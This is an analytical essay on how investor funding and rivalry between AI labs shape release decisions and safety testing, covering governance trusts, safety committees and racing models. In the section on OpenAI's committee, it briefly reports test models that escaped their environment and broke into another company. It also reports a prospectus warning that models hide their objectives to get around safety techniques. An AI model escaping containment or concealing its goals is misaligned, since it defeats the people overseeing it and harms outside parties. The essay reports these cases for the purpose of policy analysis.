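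Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation didn't seem to put investors off. Axios had suggested in June that some would pay less for the shares because of it, but the shares sold above the expected price range. Unequal voting rights are also common now. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

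Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, so a fall in the share price would cost them a lot of money even though nobody can vote them out. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their motive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, because a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

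Public shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagreed or left. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company. Even then, the trust would choose most of the directors.

### Could the trust stop a launch?

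The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors to stop the release, or else help replace those directors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. This is compatible with Popular AI's account if the trust acts through the directors it chose. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice presumably gives the trust's directors time to object.

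The trust has not always had its majority, however. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, leaving three trust-appointed directors on a board of six, where the chief executive can normally break a tie. So when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. Nobody has reported that they wanted to, but the trust was slow to restore the majority its power depends on, and the seat was still empty in early October.

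The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these can probably stand up to impatient investors, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model needed another month of testing.

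Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders wanted to launch a model and the trust's directors didn't, the outcome might therefore depend on the staff, many of whom own shares. No such dispute has become public, and the trust is not known to have blocked a release.

Some investors still have financial influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which is the closest any of Anthropic's known funding terms comes to a condition on releases. But $30 billion is only about an eighth of what Anthropic had after its IPO, so it could afford to miss a target. The same documents cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

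### What Anthropic told investors about safety

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic does not rank these on the cover of its prospectus.

Critics complain that this doesn't bind the company to caution. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. Delaware law does require a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects. But Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) objects that Anthropic's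 disclosures describe its efforts and not their results.

Mowshowitz puts part of the prospectus under the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", so investors have had some warning that the company may give up money for other goals. But the warning is too general to restrict when Anthropic can launch.

One answer is that Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, protects directors who choose to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

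This protection probably matters little for a short delay. American courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, so directors of a conventional company could also postpone a launch by a month. It matters more if a lab wants to keep a profitable model off the market for good. Even then, it permits the directors to give up the money but doesn't require them to. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, so their experience offers little guidance.

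Anthropic was more forthcoming about the dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. That is a good reason to spend longer on testing, but Anthropic presented it as a risk to the business.

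### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper than Anthropic's, which require directors to weigh shareholders' interests against other things. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted terms from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their not opposing its restructuring. On safety and security questions, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to ignore shareholders' interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

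The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a safeguard of this kind has delayed releases at either lab. But the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or explain the delays, so it doesn't show whether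 OpenAI was short of money at the time.

Both sides have to consent in writing to cancel the agreement, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would break the agreement. For other material changes to the committee's authority, the nonprofit has to give the attorney general advance notice but doesn't need permission. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

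An IPO would not automatically give new shareholders control, because OpenAI would generally need the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. Not For Private Gain still calls for OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

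Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, but a year later the group was more worried about how the terms worked in practice. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not yet done so. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

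The power to halt releases also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Earlier that month the models had crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the tests three days later. There is no evidence that money was behind the quick restart. A committee concerned only with launches would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs in time.

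### When directors fear running out of money

Suppose OpenAI had two months of cash left and the committee wanted three more months of testing. The directors would have to ignore the shareholders' losses. But one of them could argue that OpenAI can't carry out its mission if it goes bankrupt, so launching the model now would serve humanity. The agreement doesn't clearly rule out this argument.

Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. On that reading, the company's survival is useful only if it helps the mission. A director who also sits on the company's board may find this harder to accept than an outsider would.

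The nonprofit also has a financial interest in OpenAI. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion and could pay for medical research and other charitable work. Strictly speaking, the directors should ignore this interest when deciding about safety, because the nonprofit is a shareholder too. They would still find it hard to extend red-teaming by a few weeks if that meant losing most of the charity's wealth.

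A director following the rule would leave *g*, *r* and *f* (the revenue, competitive position and funding that OpenAI loses by waiting) out of the earlier formula for testing time. *L* would include the harm to everyone, not only OpenAI's losses. But if the formula counted no loss from waiting, the best testing time would be infinite. The director would therefore have to count what the public loses by getting a useful model later, and an optimistic executive could easily use that loss to argue for a launch.

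Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safeguards have been publicly tested by a cash shortage. OpenAI probably has more than a year of cash, and Anthropic has far more. But the control Anthropic's founders hold would be much less useful if the money ran out, because investors who can't outvote them can still refuse to buy new shares or demand a change in the rules before they pay.

### Two launches in September 2026

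In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning IPOs, but they took different approaches to safeguards. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful cyber abilities. It also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop users' tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

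Anthropic loosened its safeguards in updated versions of Fable and Mythos after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. It said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity.

If a shortage of cash were the main influence on safeguards, the labs should have done the opposite of what they did, because OpenAI was trying to raise money that month and Anthropic already had plenty. But Anthropic was much closer to its IPO, so it may have been especially keen to please customers. Its safeguards may also have been too strict to begin with. A filter that stops blocking harmless medical questions makes a model more useful without making it more dangerous, and Axios doesn't report how many of the interventions were mistakes.

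OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only two months before, and another incident involving a new model would have been very embarrassing. Restricting Astra's most dangerous abilities also let OpenAI release the rest of the model to the public without first making those abilities safe for everyone.

OpenAI was not cautious in every respect. It had promised to update its safety framework before any model reached a critical level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra critical without making that update, and was working out the safeguards as it went along. However, OpenAI had slowed some of its training in August while it prepared new safeguards.

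### Investors as a brake

Investors want different things from a launch. Those who plan to sell their shares in an IPO may welcome a model that raises the price quickly, while the buyers have more reason to want careful testing because they will still own the shares if a serious fault appears later.

A public failure could be very expensive for a lab that is about to sell shares. A 1% fall in OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would erase $12.5 billion, more than the $11 billion it had raised by early November. Altman upset SoftBank's shareholders when he postponed the IPO, citing safety, but going public just before another serious incident could have upset far more people.

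Investors who buy shares can sue over a misleading prospectus, which encourages a lab to be honest about its testing but doesn't require it to test more. Anthropic could face claims from shareholders if it described tests that it hadn't run. But if it admits that its tests may miss a catastrophic fault, shareholders can't easily complain later that they weren't warned.

That helps explain why nearly a third of Anthropic's filing is devoted to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Ritter told CBS that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings. Legal liability may even discourage openness outside the filing. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

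Business customers can restrain a lab more immediately, since many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice if a model becomes unreliable. Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But customer pressure doesn't always make a lab more careful, since the September update was a response to customers who wanted fewer safeguards.

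Customers also care most about faults that would hurt their own business. A bank will want to know whether Claude invents figures or leaks private data. It has much less reason to pay for months of tests on whether a stranger could use the model to make a pathogen. Chakravorti has a similar complaint about the prospectus, which covers the risks of AI to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

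An insurer that had to pay for that wider harm would want to know how thoroughly a lab had tested its models, and could charge more if the testing was poor. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

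## How far is this pressure distinct from rivalry?

Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's need for money comes from competition, because how much a lab has to spend depends largely on its rivals. But once a lab has signed contracts to spend the money, it would owe it even if those rivals closed. Financial pressure and rivalry can therefore need different remedies even when they have the same origin. If the labs agreed to slow down, OpenAI would still owe Oracle. More funding would help OpenAI pay that bill, but it would still be competing with Google.

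### Three positions

The case for treating financing pressure as a separate cause rests partly on evidence from other industries, where companies that suddenly had less cash had more injuries than others in the same industry. AI labs with the same rivals also have very different finances. In late 2026, Anthropic had about $240 billion while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. If OpenAI rushes its releases more than Anthropic over the next year, rivalry alone would be a poor explanation.

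The opposite position is that financing pressure is just rivalry in another form, since labs need so much money only because they have rivals. Research and development accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's operating loss in 2025. A lab with no competitors could train a new model every few years and sell access to the old one in between. Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that more cash often leads directly to better models, in which case each lab has to raise roughly as much as the others. Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

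Rivalry helps explain why the labs took on these costs, but they would still have to pay them if their rivals disappeared. Rivalry also isn't the only reason for the spending. The leaders of both labs want to build far more capable AI for its own sake, and customers would pay for a better model even if the only alternative were the same lab's old one.

A third position is that the two pressures strengthen each other. A lab loses customers to a rival's better model, its slower growth puts off investors, and with less cash it builds a weaker next model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes labs as racing for market share and investors' cash at once, and thinks this will produce the worst possible outcomes.

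Anthropic went through the beginning of such a cycle in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that its models had a rough third quarter, when people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by only about 45% in the third. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, the finance chief, Krishna Rao, and other executives then briefed major investors to calm their concerns. Competition had made investors concerned within months, but the cycle went no further because they bought the shares anyway.

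### Where money fits in the racing models

Researchers were writing about AI races long before the labs had bills this large, and their models mostly leave money out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

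Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s · e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e · n),

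or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *e* and µ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%, and with five it is 80%.

In the model, a team with no competitors gains nothing by cutting safety, so it takes every precaution. The model therefore excludes financing pressure.

Money could still affect safety by changing a team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team then wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If investors gave the runner-up enough money to cut the lead to 0.2, the chance would rise to 80%. By this reasoning, OpenAI's trouble raising money could make Anthropic more careful if Anthropic knows it is ahead.

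If cash buys capability as reliably as Pejic thinks, µ may also be high, meaning that capability matters much more than cutting corners. With two teams and *e* at 1, a µ of 2 is enough for both to take every precaution. But this result assumes a single race. Real labs release one model after another, and sales of each model help pay for the next, so a lab that cuts corners now can gain capability later.

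Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discussed continuing races of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they worked at OpenAI. They say that responsible development takes time as well as money for testing and research. Delay hurts a company more if the first to launch gets the best customers, or secures scarce chips and researchers before the others. When one company cuts its safety work to go faster, the others have a reason to do the same, until all of them have riskier products and roughly the same places in the race as before.

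This argument treats safety spending as a cost but assumes the company can pay its bills. The company decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the return with what it could earn elsewhere. Even a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile, so an ordinary profit motive can leave safety underfunded without rivals or a cash shortage.

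Cash affects one of the five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list, which is that a company should lose little if it is careful and the others are not. A lab with years of cash can survive a few months of losing customers while it finds out whether its rivals will keep their word, but a lab that is about to run out can't. Financing pressure could therefore make rivalry worse by making it too risky to trust a competitor.

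They also admit that being first may not be much of an advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and save on research. OpenAI released ChatGPT months before Anthropic released Claude, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had 70% more revenue.

### Taking away one pressure at a time

Ideally, we would separate the two pressures by comparing a lab that has rivals but plenty of cash with one that needs cash but has no rivals. Google fits the first description fairly well. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022 and ended the year with about $114 billion in cash and securities.

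OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that an employee who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought it wasn't ready. The governance head replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

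Google also released a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing its safety documents. It released the model as an experiment on 25 March 2025, but didn't publish the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the late model card doesn't prove otherwise.

Google's release of Bard is good evidence that a lab can hurry without being short of cash, but not that a shortage would have made no difference. Google also had investors to worry about, although it didn't need their money. Alphabet's shares had lost almost 40% of their value in 2022, and they lost about $100 billion more in one day after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. Chatbots also threatened Google's search business, so it had more to lose to a rival than a young company would.

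Some investors will evidently fund a lab that holds off on releasing products, even when it has strong rivals. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion, without releasing anything.

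But these investors knew what they were buying, and many of them were betting on Sutskever personally. The company also needed very little money compared with its rivals. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, $3 billion would last 24 days. And a lab with no customers loses no sales by waiting. A lab's plans can also change for reasons other than money. Sutskever said in November 2025 that he might release something sooner than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

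DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund and had no outside investors in its early years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the obstacle was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none.

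R1 shows that a lab without outside investors can release a poorly protected model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was in a hurry. DeepSeek may have tested the model for months and had other priorities. It was also much smaller than the American labs, worked under different laws, and gave its model away, so it had less to gain from launching early. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a successor to R1 after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. A lab that needed the revenue might have found the wait harder, though it couldn't have sold a model that didn't work.

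Anthropic in 2022 is the closest example of a company with investors but no race. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the founders kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. Investors didn't prevent the company from waiting, even though it already depended on outside money. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race.

Anthropic's decision to stop holding back its chatbot after ChatGPT succeeded does not clearly show that rivals matter more than investors. Investors also learned from ChatGPT's success that people wanted chatbots, which made a lab without one harder to fund. Before that, nobody knew how much money Anthropic was giving up by waiting.

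These comparisons support the view that rivalry alone can make a lab hurry and that outside investors don't always do so. Financing pressure should be easiest to see in a lab that has no serious rivals and is about to run out of money, but no frontier lab has been in that position.

### Dividing the blame

Even if we knew exactly how strong each pressure was, we couldn't always say how much of the lost testing each had caused. The earlier formula for testing time shows why. With the same invented numbers, the best testing time for the lab is

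T* = 5 × ln(400/weekly cost of delay),

with the cost in millions of dollars. Each week of delay costs $50 million in lost sales. Suppose it also costs $50 million in ground lost to rivals (*r*) and $100 million in damage to the lab's funding (*f*).

| Pressure on the lab | Weekly cost of delay | Testing time | Chance of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50 million | 10.4 weeks | 2.5% |
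| Rivalry only | $100 million | 6.9 weeks | 5% |
| Funding only | $150 million | 4.9 weeks | 7.5% |
| Both | $200 million | 3.5 weeks | 10% |

Funding pressure and rivalry together shorten testing by 6.9 weeks, from 10.4 to 3.5. If we add funding first, it accounts for 5.5 of the lost weeks and rivalry for the other 1.4. If we add rivalry first, each accounts for about 3.5. Funding's share of the lost testing is therefore 79% or 50%, depending only on which pressure we add first.

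The order matters because the early weeks of testing find the most faults. A lab that has already cut the least useful weeks is more reluctant to cut the rest, so whichever pressure we add second seems weaker. We could average the two orders, which attributes 4.5 weeks, or 65%, to funding. That is a reasonable way to divide the effect between the two pressures, but it is a convention that studying the lab more closely could not confirm.

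The chance of failure, in the last column, is easier to divide. Funding adds 5 percentage points and rivalry adds 2.5, regardless of which is added first. In this model, the chance of failure at launch is the weekly cost of delay divided by $2 billion, so each extra dollar of weekly cost adds the same risk. This is the better measure for safety, since people care about failures, not the number of weeks. But the split depends on the exponential curve and on the assumption that damage to the lab's funding is unrelated to its rivals.

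### When the rival is after the same investors

A company competing for funding can hurt a rival without taking its customers. According to Landymore, an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. The IPO gave investors another place to put their money and a company to compare OpenAI with.

Pejic thinks the comparison did much of the damage. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, on lower revenue, so he asks why anyone would choose OpenAI's shares without a heavy discount. But accepting a low price would leave OpenAI with less cash and also hurt its reputation as a leader. He calls this a "down-round trap". (The ratio depends on the non-cash donation charge in Anthropic's accounts.)

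He also argues that OpenAI would have been better off if Anthropic's IPO had gone better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that the sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, after earlier expectations of $2 trillion. A higher price and a long rally might have persuaded investors that they could afford a second, riskier AI company. So one lab's success can make it easier for another to raise funds, and labs don't simply divide a fixed amount of money.

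Competition with Anthropic can't explain all of OpenAI's difficulties, since OpenAI cut its funding target and valuation two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Some investors may have been saving money for Anthropic's IPO, which they had known about since June, but they also had doubts about OpenAI's figures.

Suppose that $60 million of the $100 million in weekly funding damage in the example above exists only because investors could choose a rival instead. Without rivals, the lab would avoid both that $60 million and the $50 million in lost ground. It would test for 7.5 weeks, and its chance of failure would fall from 10% to 4.5%. If it still had rivals but no longer needed investors, it would test for 6.9 weeks and have a 5% chance of failure.

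Removing rivals would therefore lower the risk by 5.5 points, and removing the need for money would lower it by 5. These add up to 10.5 points, but doing both would lower the risk by only 7.5. Either change would end the contest, so both figures include the damage it causes.

The imaginary test of removing a lab's rivals is also complicated for Anthropic because Google is a rival, an investor and a supplier. Without Google, Anthropic would have one fewer competitor, but it would also have less money and far fewer chips. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale alongside the IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this purchase reduced the conditional funding Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion.

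### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the replacement as a set of safety goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

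Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one careful company stopped while the others carried on.

techtrenches.dev sets the change beside Anthropic's finances. The company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, in the same month that it raised $30 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did. The funding round closed 12 days before the new policy came out, so Anthropic already had the investors' commitment. It had also kept the promise through its $13 billion round in September 2025.

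Money could still have been part of the reason. A company that may have to stop developing its product is a riskier investment, and Anthropic expected to burn cash in 2026 and was planning far larger compute purchases. Its revenue grew by $6.9 billion between the first quarter and the second. If a pause had prevented all of that growth, a three-month delay would have cost Anthropic about 23% of the $30 billion it had just raised, which it could have afforded once but not every quarter.

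However, much of that loss would have gone to competitors. If no other lab had a better model to offer, most of Anthropic's customers would have waited. Kaplan's argument would also be just as strong if Anthropic had unlimited money, because it concerns what other labs would do during a pause. Rivalry is therefore enough to explain the decision. Financing may have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

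Anthropic staff have also blamed competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, said Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). But Coxon worked on training models, so, like the testers at OpenAI, he was better placed to notice competitors than investors.

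Dropping the promise didn't by itself shorten any test. Two months later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though it was no longer bound by a promise to do so.

### If every lab slowed down together

In June 2026, Anthropic said in a report that it would pause if the other leading labs verifiably did the same. In September, its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would check.

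Anthropic committed to hosting those evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the limits on speed needed agreement across the industry and help from the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested in November that Congress set speed limits by law, and said that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards his proposed rules.

A joint slowdown would be an unusually good test of financing pressure because, in theory, no lab would gain on another, but the labs would still have to pay their bills.

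Anthropic could probably cover its costs. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, it would take in $289 billion by the end of 2030, when $452 billion of its compute commitments will have come due. Its $240 billion would cover the $163 billion difference and leave about $77 billion for all its other costs over more than four years. That is tight, but it assumes no revenue growth, which is very pessimistic.

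OpenAI would be in financial trouble much sooner, because from 2027 it will owe Oracle alone more each year than it now takes in. An agreement that kept its revenue flat would prevent it from carrying out its plans, even if no competitor overtook it. Its investors would therefore have good reason to press for a launch.

Sales could still grow if research slowed. 华尔街见闻's *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？答案未必悲观* (2026) quotes Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, who thinks the industry could shift from spending on construction to earning money from what it has already built. A lab could move computers from training to serving customers. Hsiao's *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (2026) likewise says that a joint slowdown could give labs some financial relief.

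This has led some to suspect that the labs want a slowdown to save money. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash, suggested that their warnings were hype to hide slowing growth. Hsiao finds no public evidence that costs were behind the proposals. Anthropic had little need of financial relief in September, and it was still adding compute. *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced on 10 June that it was seeking about $35 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. Amodei renewed his call for governments to be able to block dangerous systems the same day. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but points out that he wasn't worried enough to delay the IPO.

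Some investors would oppose even a slowdown that treated every lab equally. On 14 September, the first Monday after Amodei's essay, shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6% and Samsung's fell 4%. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to the labs and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it wants the whole industry to grow, whichever lab is ahead.

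A slowdown may also be illegal if companies agree on it together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to hold back progress, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

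The lawsuit also uses a July statement against the companies. In it, senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The statement is good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure from rivals, but it doesn't rule out pressure from investors.

Askell and colleagues accept that antitrust law usually protects customers, for example by preventing price fixing. But they think competition can hurt the public when it leads companies to neglect safety, and that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety work while still competing on research. This defense works better for an agreement on testing than for one that limits the speed of progress, because such a limit restricts the research itself. An agreement that saved every participant billions of dollars would also be harder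 to defend.

### What each answer would mean for remedies

If financing pressure is only a form of rivalry, giving labs more money won't relieve it much, because they will spend the money on competing and their rivals will try to match them. Anthropic's recent history fits this. It raised about $213 billion in 2026, and its compute plans grew by far more, although they now stretch over more years. On this view, relieving the pressure requires a law or an agreement that applies to all the labs.

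If financing pressure is a separate cause, an agreement between labs to slow down would still leave some of them under pressure to release models quickly, so the way they raise money would also have to change. Investors could pay on fixed dates, as SoftBank did in its February 2026 deal with OpenAI, instead of when revenue reaches a target. Suppliers could let a lab postpone part of its minimum payment when a safety problem delays a model. Neither change would cost investors or suppliers much if the delay lasted a few weeks, but they would want proof that safety was the real reason for it.

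If each pressure strengthens the other, it makes sense to start with whichever is easier to reduce. In the funding contest example, either ending the rivalry or securing the lab's funding would cut the chance of failure by about half. Whichever remedy came second would add less than it would have alone, because the contest would already be over.

A government could pay for testers and computers to examine every lab's models, which would make testing faster without making any lab richer. It could also fund a lab that didn't need to sell anything or satisfy investors, though the government might still want that lab to beat another country's lab. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team makes the race more dangerous, so a public lab would do better to replace a competitor or merge with one than to join the race.

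A required minimum testing time would work whichever pressure was stronger. In the example with both pressures, a ten-week minimum would lower the chance of failure from 10% to about 2.7%, provided the lab didn't respond by hiring fewer testers. It would also leave the lab's bills unpaid for another six and a half weeks, which a lab with very little cash might not survive.
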